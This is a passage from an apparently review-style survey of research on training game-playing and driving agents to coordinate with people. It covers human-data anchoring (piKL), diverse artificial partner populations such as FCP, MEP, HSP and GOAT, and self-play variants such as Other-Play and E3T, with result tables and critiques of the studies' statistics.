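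DORA recalculates the policies from the values alone, while Diplodocus uses the piKL rule. The piKL anchor stays fixed throughout training, so Diplodocus cannot gradually drift away from human play. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a version of DORA whose networks began as imitations of people, it still drifted, becoming worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

A single λ would describe only one kind of player, so the program draws a λ for each player in each simulation. During play, Diplodocus usually draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A player with λ = 0.1 stays fairly close to the imitation policy, while a player with λ = 0.0001 mostly chooses the actions with the highest estimated value. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001 but assumes that the other players don't know this. It therefore plays nearly a best response to a mixed population of human-like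 players, most of whom make fewer blunders than the imitation policy would.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games, 50 per agent, with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one, and the researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the λ values used in training: 0.0001 and 0.1 for Low, and 0.01 and 0.1 for High. BRBot is a human-model agent. The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

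| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The average score is 14.3%, so DORA scored slightly below average and Diplodocus scored nearly twice the average. Two people had higher averages than Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

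The advantage over BRBot was clearer in games among artificial players, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28% and BRBot averaged 18%, with standard errors of 1%. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Overall, the evidence strongly favours human data over pure self-play in this game, and more weakly favours anchored self-play over a best response to a clone.

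Negotiation is a large part of ordinary Diplomacy. Cicero, which a team at Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, plays the version with written messages by combining a language model with strategic reasoning, and it also keeps its play close to human data. Staying close to human data matters even more in this version, because an agent that negotiates has to use words as people use them and make the moves that people would expect after such a conversation.

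### Three uses of the anchor in Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied piKL to two-player Hanabi in three steps. They first trained an imitation policy on about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, in which people averaged 15.88 points.

The first step produces a better model of people. The researchers generated 250,000 new games by searching with the piKL rule, using λ values around 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then trained a second network to imitate these games, with the approximate λ as an input, so they can set the simulated person's skill level. The original imitation policy averaged 19.72 with its own copy, and the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ.

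In the second step, the agent learns a best response to this model. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the action with the highest Q(a), even if its lead were tiny and came from a quirk of the simulated partner. The new agent instead chooses the action with the highest

Q(a) + 0.1 · log τ(a).

The added term is close to zero for common human actions and strongly negative for very rare ones. So when two actions have almost the same value, the agent picks the one a person would be more likely to choose. It can still take an unusual action if that action is much better.

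The third step happens during the game and guards against blunders in unfamiliar situations. The agent simulates the next moves before acting, using the policy from the second step as its anchor. With a fairly high λ of 2, the agent follows this policy unless the search finds a serious mistake.

Hu and colleagues compared the new agent with an ordinary human-model agent trained on the original imitation policy. In the first experiment, 56 people of varied experience each played one game with a human expert, one with the human-model agent and one with the new agent, without knowing which was which. A team that lost all three lives scored 0.

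| Participants | With a human expert | With the human-model agent | With the three-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The other two participants were newcomers. The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be chance. Even the new agent's lead of 2.6 points over human experts is only about 1.4 standard errors, by a rough calculation that treats the games as independent. The clearest difference is that experts scored far better with each other than with either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on other websites, so the training data contained few of their games. An agent anchored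 to human behaviour follows the conventions of the people in its dataset, which other groups may not share.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 for every point. They averaged 22.23 points with the three-step agent over 113 games and 21.21 with the human-model agent over 111 games (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum score of 25 in 31.9% of games with the three-step agent and 22.5% with the human-model agent (p = 0.058). Both differences favour the three-step agent, but neither is significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so any improvement might come from the better human model, the regularised training or the search.

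### Driving with half an hour of data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to simulated traffic. They first trained a clone to imitate human driving in 200 nine-second scenes, about 30 minutes in total, recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Self-play agents then controlled all the cars and received one point for reaching their destination. The training objective also penalised divergence from the clone, with a weight of λ = 0.06.

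Since no person could drive in the simulator, the researchers replaced all cars but one with recordings of human drivers. They did this in 10,000 scenes the agents had not seen in training.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Goals reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
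| Anchored training among recorded drivers | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

The anchor roughly halved collisions with recorded drivers and slightly reduced collisions between copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play was the better form of training, because the anchored self-play agent reached more goals than the agent trained among recorded drivers. But the anchored agent also collided more often, so the conclusion depends on how much a collision should count. Recorded drivers are also a limited test, because they follow the same path whatever the agent does and may run into it from behind.

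The score in Hanabi or Diplomacy measures everything the player is trying to achieve, but a driving reward for reaching a destination leaves out patience, courtesy and a comfortable distance from other cars. The agent has to learn these from human data too, through the penalty for departing from human behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether the penalty can fully make up for what the reward omits.

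*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large traffic model trained on Waymo recordings. Its agents scored 0.741 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for self-play anchored to a simple clone. Using a much weaker traffic model as the anchor lowered the score only to about 0.73, so the anchor did not have to be excellent.

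Rewarding the agent for actions that are likely under the traffic model, without penalising divergence from it, did not improve realism over plain self-play. A possible explanation comes from the piKL formulas. A reward of log τ(a) is highest for the single most likely action, so it pushes the agent to take that action every time, whereas the divergence is lowest when the agent varies its actions as people do.

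*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data the anchor needs when simulation takes little compute. The agents drove for the equivalent of about 63 years in simulation. They were again tested among recorded drivers, and only collisions that the agent caused were counted.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Driving off the road |
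|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data gave nearly all the benefit. Collisions also became less severe. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% with plain self-play to 2.0% with an anchored agent whose at-fault collision rate was 0.6%. Part of the improvement came from slower driving. Plain self-play agents took an average of 38 time steps to finish a scene and anchored agents took 64, because people do not try to arrive as fast as physically possible. A designer could instead change the reward to discourage rushing, and other researchers have trained self-play drivers without human data by tuning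 nine separate reward terms.

In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The researchers also tested their agents with simple rule-based drivers, which can react, but not with people. The study is therefore good evidence that a little data makes self-play agents drive more like people in recordings, but weaker evidence that the agents would cope with people who respond to them.

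### Data, λ and inherited mistakes

Half an hour of human data was enough for anchored self-play in driving, but a small dataset was not enough in two-player Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues limited several methods to 1,858 two-player human games and tested the resulting agents with human proxies. Anchored self-play averaged 12.76 points, little better than the 10.16 of plain self-play. An ordinary human-model agent averaged 19.41 with the same data, and an agent trained without any human data averaged 21.04. The imitation policy used as the anchor scored only 2.12. In the three-player game, however, with 1,221 human games, anchored self-play scored higher than the human-model agent, 14.03 to 11.89.

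One plausible reason for the difference is that a few minutes of traffic show how fast people drive and how much room they leave, and these habits apply almost everywhere. A Hanabi convention may concern one kind of hint in one kind of position, and a small dataset may contain few examples of it.

Even with enough data, the designers have to choose λ. It is measured in the same units as the value of an action, so a good setting for one game is little help in choosing one for another. Diplodocus used values from 0.0001 to 0.1 for most of a game in which the maximum score is 1, while the Hanabi agent modelled people with values from 1 to 10 in a game with a maximum score of 25. The best setting also depends on whom the agent is meant to resemble. In the chess experiments of Jacob and colleagues, search predicted strong players best with less weight on the human policy than was best for weak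 players. Stronger players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. Drawing λ from a range, as Diplodocus does, avoids tuning the agent to one kind of person, but the designers still have to choose the range.

The penalty applies equally to departures from a useful convention and from a common mistake. Suppose people choose a bad action 99 times for every time they choose a better one. Under the piKL rule, the agent prefers the better action only if it is worth at least λ · log 99 ≈ 4.6λ more, so it avoids people's large errors but keeps their small ones. Useful conventions are less affected by this trade-off, because breaking one with partners who follow it also lowers the agent's reward.

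The driving studies found both effects. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human actions they had reconstructed from the recordings, cars left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the data. Their anchored agents learned to avoid most of these errors, but left the road more often as λ increased. In the 2026 study, the clone made from 30 minutes of driving completed only 37% of scenes when it controlled a car among recorded drivers. The agent anchored to it drove far better, but left the road more than twice as often as an agent trained without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how good a clone has to be, or exactly how reinforcement learning corrects its mistakes.

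## Training with many artificial partners

Anchored self-play still needs recordings of people, and the agent inherits some of their mistakes. Other researchers argue that human data is unnecessary. They say that if an agent trains with enough different artificial partners, any person it meets will play much like at least one of them, and the agent will already know how to respond.

In the corridor example, suppose half of the training partners keep left, half keep right, and each stays on its side for ten meetings. The agent can't know in advance which kind it has met, so its best policy is to guess at the first meeting and copy the partner afterwards. An agent with this policy averages 0.95 with people, although none of its training data came from people. If 80% of the training partners kept right, the agent would also learn to start on the right, and its average would rise to 0.98. If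 all of them kept left, it would have no reason to learn copying, and an agent that always keeps left scores 0.2 with people. Including the habits people have in the partner population therefore matters much more than matching their proportions.

With n partners π₁, …, πₙ, the agent learns the policy π that maximises

(1/n) Σ J(π, πᵢ).

The agent is trained to be the best response to the whole population of partners. It doesn't know which partner it is playing with, so it needs some memory of what the partner has done to work this out during the game.

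### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the best-known version of the idea. The DeepMind researchers first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point. Together, these agents cover many conventions. The researchers kept three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained network, the copy that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished agent. These represent a beginner, an average player and an expert, and saving them required no extra training.

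A new agent then trained with all 96 partners. The partners no longer learned, so only the agent adapted. If the partners had kept learning, they would have adapted to the agent too, and the group might have settled on conventions that outsiders don't share.

To find out what the weaker checkpoints contribute, the researchers trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. They measured the average number of soups delivered per game across the five standard kitchens.

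| Partner in the test | Trained with all checkpoints | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that has trained only with experts is nearly useless with a partner who does nothing sensible, and with the human proxy it delivers less than half as many soups as an agent that also trained with weaker partners. The number of training runs mattered less. FCP delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy after four runs, which supplied 12 partners, 10.6 after 32 runs and 10.8 after 128. Varying the partners' skill therefore seems to have helped more in these kitchens than adding conventions. Giving the partners different kinds of neural network raised the score from 4.7 to 7.0 when training left out checkpoints, but didn't help when it included them.

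In the study with 114 people, teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including the human-model agent (p < .001 for each comparison). People also preferred it as a partner, although the preference over the human-model agent was barely significant (p = .047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, people sometimes preferred other agents.

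To explain the advantage, the researchers examined how the agents moved. The FCP agent spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked it less often. Unlike the human-model agent, it also used both cooking pots almost equally. Some participants said that certain partners walked around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved aside.

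### How strong was the human-model agent?

This result is the main evidence that artificial partners can replace human data, but the study's human-model agent relied on little of it. Its clone learned from half of five games per kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. The DeepMind paper reports a smaller difference, 12,000 time steps per kitchen against 18,000. But five games of 1,200 steps make 6,000 steps, so the 12,000 figure apparently counts each step twice, once for each player, while the 18,000 figure counts each step once. The researchers describe their clones as comparable to the 2019 ones, but a clone trained on so few games can have learned only a few people's habits.

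The comparison is also between training with 96 partners and training with one, so the DeepMind experiment cannot separate the benefit of many partners from the benefit of artificial ones. Knott and colleagues had already found that training with 20 clones makes an agent more robust than training with a single clone, and the DeepMind researchers themselves suggest combining human-like play with variety.

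Liang and colleagues later tested both kinds of agent with 80 people and found the opposite order. In Counter Circuit, teams with the ordinary human-model agent averaged 53.5 points and teams with the FCP agent 26.2. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a version of the same kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, the averages were 85.3 and 34.4. This time the FCP agent's partners came from eight training runs instead of 32, and it trained for 100 million steps instead of a billion. The smaller population probably explains only part of the gap, because FCP with eight runs had still delivered 9.1 soups with the DeepMind proxy. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and showed the agent the kitchen in different ways. FCP therefore does not seem to be better than human-model agents in general.

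### Adding variety on purpose

FCP depends on chance to make its partners different, and separate training runs may end up playing in much the same way. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, rewards variety directly. Let π̄ be the average of the partners' policies,

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s).

While the partners are learning, each receives a bonus for increasing the entropy of their average policy, π̄. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the available actions. If two partners in Coordination Ring both always walk clockwise, the entropy of π̄ is 0. If one always walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

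However, two partners that choose a direction at random at every step also produce an entropy of 0.69, so the bonus can reward noise as much as distinct habits. Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments suggest that training with noisy partners that lack habits prepares an agent poorly for interacting with people.

Results with people are mixed. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the MEP agent scored 76.2 in Counter Circuit, about three times as much as the FCP agent, and 64.0 in Multi-Strategy Counter, about twice as much. In another study, which gave both methods populations of 36 partners, MEP scored 321 points and FCP scored 317 in a kitchen called Many Orders.

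That study comes from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which points out a problem that extra training runs and an entropy bonus are unlikely to fix. All of these partners try to maximise the official score, but people may want something else. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomato soup takes much more walking. Every partner in the FCP population learned to make onion soup, so the agent did too. When a person began a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made it worthless.

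The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward of the form

Σ wₖ · (number of times event k happens),

where the events include picking up an ingredient and delivering a soup, and the weights wₖ are random. One partner may like handling tomatoes, while another may dislike delivering soup. Each partner learns alongside an assistant that receives the ordinary score. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers count the events in each partner's games and keep the partners whose counts differ most. Partners from MEP, which pursue the ordinary score, make up half of the final population.

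The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This is weaker than it sounds, because a reward that is always zero makes all ways of playing equally good and so satisfies the statement. In practice, the method depends on the researchers picking events that people care about, which takes knowledge of the task.

In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent scored 278 points with a hand-written partner that only put tomatoes into pots, while the FCP and MEP agents scored 16 and 20. The researchers also recruited 60 people, about a dozen for each of five kitchens. They first let people play freely and rank the agents, then asked them to score as high as possible. People clearly preferred the HSP agent. In Distant Tomato, it added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times a game on average, and the other agents never did. When people chose onions,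 HSP scored almost as well as FCP, with 340 points to FCP's 344. In Many Orders, HSP scored 383 points, about 60 more than the other agents, mainly because it used a pot that they tended to ignore. In the three kitchens with only onions, HSP did clearly better than the others in Counter Circuit and about as well in the other two.

### Generating new partners

A population of 36 or 96 partners still covers only a small number of playing styles. GAMMA, a method from Liang and colleagues, uses a generative model that turns a short code into a partner with a consistent style, so it can produce as many partners as training requires. The model can also learn from artificial players instead of people. The researchers trained it on 100,000 recorded games between members of a population. Codes that lie between those of two known partners can then produce partners with intermediate or mixed styles.

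Agents trained with generated partners usually scored higher with people than agents trained with the population those partners were generated from. With the FCP population, GAMMA raised the average score from 26.2 to 57.9 in Counter Circuit and from 34.4 to 65.4 in Multi-Strategy Counter. With the MEP population, it raised the score from 64.0 to 88.3 in Multi-Strategy Counter, but the increase from 76.2 to 81.1 in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save walking and noticed that the agent, which had trained with partners generated from the FCP population, started doing the same.

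The model can't supply a strategy that is entirely missing from its data. Liang and colleagues also used a population from CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to score well with their own copies and badly with one another. The researchers suspect that CoMeDi's safeguard against partners that sabotage the game kept onion cooks and tomato cooks, who can ruin each other's soup, out of the same population in Multi-Strategy Counter. None of the CoMeDi partners used tomatoes, and neither did the generated ones. The agent trained on generated partners scored only 34.7 with people, compared with 27.1 for the agent trained on the CoMeDi population itself.

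Even a good generative model wastes training time if it keeps producing partners the agent can already handle. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GOAT, a method in which a second program, the adversary, searches for codes that produce partners the agent handles badly.

An adversary that simply looked for the lowest score would choose partners nobody could work with. When the researchers tried this, it got stuck on a small group of codes that produced low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner. GOAT therefore rewards the adversary for a high regret, defined as

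J(partner, partner) − J(partner, agent).

If a partner earns 160 points with a copy of itself but 60 with the agent, its regret is 100, and the adversary will keep choosing it until the agent improves. A partner that stands in a corner earns nothing with a copy of itself, so its regret cannot be above zero.

Regret alone would not prevent sabotage. Earlier methods rewarded partners for being incompatible, so partners could learn a kind of secret handshake, cooperating with those who completed it and sabotaging the game for everyone else. GOAT avoids this by keeping the generative model fixed while the adversary searches. Because the model learned only from cooperative games, the adversary can choose among cooperative styles but cannot teach a partner to sabotage.

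Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people. In Multi-Strategy Counter, it scored 38% higher than GAMMA trained on the MEP population, the strongest earlier method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = .35) or from MEP (p = 1.0). The researchers suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. GOAT, which used no human data, also beat the human-model agent in both kitchens. Some reported p-values, including one of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, are far too small for a study of this size, so the tests may have treated repeated measurements of the same people or games as independent. The 38% lead is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values imply.

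### Blocked states and human limits

Two studies from 2026 look for variety in other places. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the places and situations that a partner avoids. They pick a state that occurred earlier in training, such as a cook standing at a particular spot with a particular item, and penalise the partner for coming near it. The partner's reward becomes

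r − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to deliver soup but has to find a way round. A different blocked state produces a different detour, so a single network that receives the blocked state as an input can play many partners.

Blocking the only place to pick up plates would make a partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces the return, and gradually blocks the states with large reductions less often. The agent trains with copies of itself half of the time and with partners that have a blocked state the other half, and it is never told which state is blocked.

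Agents needed to train with both kinds of partner. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate runs averaged 168 points together when they had trained with both, 69 when they had trained only with the blocked partners, and 38 when they had trained only with copies. In another test, four agents had to go to four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 with their own copies but 77 in cross-play. The cross-play average was 236 with FCP and 957 with state blocking. The result fits the view of Gessler and colleagues that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure with strangers, because detours take the agent to situations that two efficient copies would never create.

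Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games in the five standard kitchens. Their agent scored highest in all five, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and received the best ratings for how smoothly the cooperation went. It outscored GAMMA and MEP even in Counter Circuit, which casts some doubt on whether those methods had almost reached the limit there. But the rival agents may have been weaker than in their original studies. FCP and MEP trained for 30 million steps, whereas the original FCP agent trained for a billion, and the researchers tuned their own method's settings for each environment. They also did not include a human-model agent, so the study compares only methods that don't use human data.

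None of these methods models the physical reasons people play differently from programs. A half-trained FCP partner plays badly because its network hasn't finished learning, while a person may know what to do but be slow to do it. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* bases its partners' limits on research into human perception and movement. In its test game, one player controls the main engine of a landing spacecraft and the other controls the side thrusters. The training partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, need another 60 to 80 to press a button, and then pause for 120 to 150 before they can act again. They also miss small changes in speed and angle. Each of the 45 partners has different delays and sharpness of perception.

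The researchers compared these constrained partners with 20 people who played the game alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, the constrained partners 1.6 times, and ordinary agents 6.1 times. Across 22 such measures combined, the constrained partners were closer to people than ordinary agents were, but their distance from people was still about 3.5 times the distance between two halves of the human group. The constrained partners also left both controls alone less often, 31% of the time compared with 45% for both people and ordinary agents.

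The teaming agents have so far been tested only with artificial partners. Averaged over four types of partner, the agent trained with constrained partners scored 251, the population-based training agent 252, and the FCP agent 244. Every agent did worst with the constrained partners, so human-like delays create a difficulty that the other populations lack. The planned study will test whether training with constrained partners helps an agent work with people.

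An agent also has to make use of the variety among its training partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent trained with 16 varied self-play partners and their earlier checkpoints. The agent switches between a few learned skills, and an extra reward encourages skills that differ from one another but work consistently across partners. In tests with 19 people, it scored higher in all five kitchens than an earlier agent that also switched between skills. The study didn't test other methods with people, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

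### What human data added

Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and artificial data, because they trained the same kind of generative model on both and tested the resulting agents with the same 80 people. The table gives average scores with one standard error. The first row is the ordinary human-model agent, which does not use the generative model.

| Source of the training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
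|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone of human players | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 85.3 ± 2.3 |
| Generative model, human games only | 59.7 ± 1.4 | 77.5 ± 2.0 |
| Generative model, FCP games | 57.9 ± 1.4 | 65.4 ± 1.2 |
| Generative model, CoMeDi games | 72.2 ± 1.6 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |
| Generative model, MEP games | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 88.3 ± 2.5 |
| Generative model, MEP games, then steered by human games | 91.1 ± 3.0 | 93.1 ± 3.2 |

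With the same type of model, MEP games were better training data than human games in both kitchens. But there were 100,000 artificial games and only a few dozen human ones. The result therefore shows that a large and varied artificial dataset can be more useful than the small human dataset researchers usually have, not that each artificial game is more useful than a human one. The choice of artificial dataset mattered just as much. CoMeDi games were better than human games in Counter Circuit but less than half as good in Multi-Strategy Counter, where the CoMeDi players never touched a tomato.

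For the last row, the researchers used the human games to adjust the model trained on MEP games and to draw partners from around the average human code. In the corridor, this would be like starting with partners who keep left and partners who keep right, then learning that most people keep right.

Steering with human games added 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in Multi-Strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. A rough calculation that treats the scores as independent puts the first gain about 2.8 standard errors above zero and the second about 1.2. The human games probably helped in Counter Circuit, but the gain in Multi-Strategy Counter could be due to chance.

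The steered agent's lead over established methods is also smaller than the 60% and 43% given in the paper's text. The scores in the paper's table give a lead of 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and a non-significant 9% (p = .43) over the ordinary human-model agent in Multi-Strategy Counter.

Human data may help more when the artificial players are worse. In an earlier round of the experiment, which the researchers label outdated, they used human games to steer a model that had learned from FCP games. The score rose from 74 to 104 in Multi-Strategy Counter and from 78 to 83 in Counter Circuit. But when the researchers let the small set of human games change the whole model instead of only the part that chooses actions, the score in Multi-Strategy Counter fell to 34. They later found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model largely fixed the problem.

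GOAT and state blocking have since outscored GAMMA in studies with people, but neither study reports a comparison with the version of GAMMA steered by human games. Better artificial partners might make that steering unnecessary, or a few dozen human games might also improve GOAT and state blocking.

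## Changing self-play itself: symmetry, varied tasks and language models

Training an agent with a population of partners takes a lot of computing time because every partner has to learn the game first. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that preparing one MEP agent for one Overcooked kitchen can take more than 15 hours on a single graphics processor, while self-play takes less than an hour.

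Some researchers therefore keep self-play but try to broaden it. They think agents trained this way fail with unfamiliar partners because two identical copies repeat one task in one way. If training makes private conventions useless, or exposes the copies to enough different situations, the agent should need neither human data nor a population of training partners.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, but agents from separate runs pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 points. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would score 0.9 every time.

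Their method, Other-Play, finds the tenth lever by relabelling the game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. The agent maximises

the average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so any one of them matches the partner's choice only a ninth of the time, but it never moves the tenth.

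In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Each copy sees its own random recolouring of every training game, so one copy's red hint may appear blue to the other. A code such as "red means discard your first card" then stops working even between copies.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of one type of agent from 2.52 to 15.32. For a stronger type, which also learned to predict whether its cards were playable, the average rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Scores with the training partner fell by less than 0.05. In a small test, people also scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent.

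The method requires designers to supply the symmetries, which in Overcooked differ from kitchen to kitchen. It also fails to prevent conventions that treat all colours alike, because relabelling the colours doesn't change them. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent of its type.

Hu and colleagues prove that two designers who both use Other-Play get the best result available to them if the game's actions and situations carry no shared labels. But people do share labels, such as left and right, and although Other-Play can remove an arbitrary convention, it cannot teach the agent which convention people use. Suppose an Other-Play agent keeps right in the corridor with probability p. It passes its own copy with probability p² + (1 − p)² and a mirrored copy with probability 2p(1 − p). These average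 ½ for every p, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the right, even if 80% of people do. Over repeated meetings, a pair of agents could still learn to choose at random until they match and then keep to those choices, for an average success rate of about 0.90 across ten meetings.

### A partner that sometimes acts at random

E3T, the method of Yan and colleagues, needs no list of symmetries. The agent trains with a copy of itself that makes some of its moves at random:

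π_partner = ε · π_random + (1 − ε) · π_agent.

The partner is skilled because it is a copy of the agent, and its random moves add variety. A second network uses the partner's recent moves to predict its next one, and the agent considers this prediction when choosing its own move. The partner receives a random guess instead of a prediction, which varies its behaviour further.

Yan and colleagues prove that when the agent later plays with the noise-free policy, it earns at most 4αε/(1 − γ)² less than that policy earns with itself. Here α is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount on later rewards. With ε = 0.5, the value used with people, and γ = 0.99, a common choice, this limit on the loss is 20,000α. The return can't exceed 100α, so the limit is too large to guarantee anything at that noise level.

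The evidence for E3T is therefore experimental. Yan and colleagues report that it matched or beat population-based methods in Overcooked with much less training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compares E3T with several later methods, and only the method that paper introduces did better.

This success is surprising, because Laidlaw and Dragan found that noisy partners without consistent habits prepare an agent poorly. E3T may succeed because its partner cooks competently for half of its moves, while the random moves mainly lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. Random moves do little to break conventions, though. In the corridor, a copy that always keeps right still does so 75% of the time when half of its moves are random, so the agent's best response is to keep right too.

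### Starting from unfamiliar situations

Gessler and colleagues directly tested how much of the trouble comes from unfamiliar situations. In their Button Game, a guessing game with buttons and light bulbs, unfamiliar bulbs were the only cause of failure. They looked for the same cause in Overcooked by changing only where training games start.

They trained ten agents and had every pair play together at intervals during training. They saved every tenth state from these games. Each agent then practised with its own copy from randomly chosen saved states, so two different agents never learned together.

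| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Unfamiliar situations explain the failure best in Forced Coordination, where varied starts almost remove the gap between the two scores. In Counter Circuit, the gap shrinks from 104 points to 44. In Coordination Ring, where the agents have to agree on a direction, it shrinks from 118 points to 71.

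The test is also a little easier than it looks, because each agent had practised from starting states that its future partners helped to create. These tests paired agents with other agents, and a person may create situations that none of the ten agents would.

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which wide experience is not enough. The cooks see only nearby squares, and only one of them can see which recipe to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but this deducts 5 points. The Test-Time kitchens have no such button, so the partners must agree on signals while they play, using the feedback after each delivery. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the uninformed cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

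Self-play agents solved these kitchens with private signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler Test-Time kitchen, they scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 in cross-play. Varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −55, and Other-Play raised it to −3.

### Training in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues vary the task itself. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is self-play in a new environment m every game:

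maximise the average over m of J(π, π; m).

The first test of CEC was the Dual Destination game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. A self-play pair learns a convention such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails when one of them meets a partner that learned the opposite. FCP agents learn to go wherever the partner doesn't, but they fail when the squares move. CEC changes the squares and the starting positions in every training game, so "red goes up" no longer solves the task. CEC agents from separate runs had not trained on the original arrangement, but they scored 0.931 when paired in it, compared with 0.955 for a perfect response.

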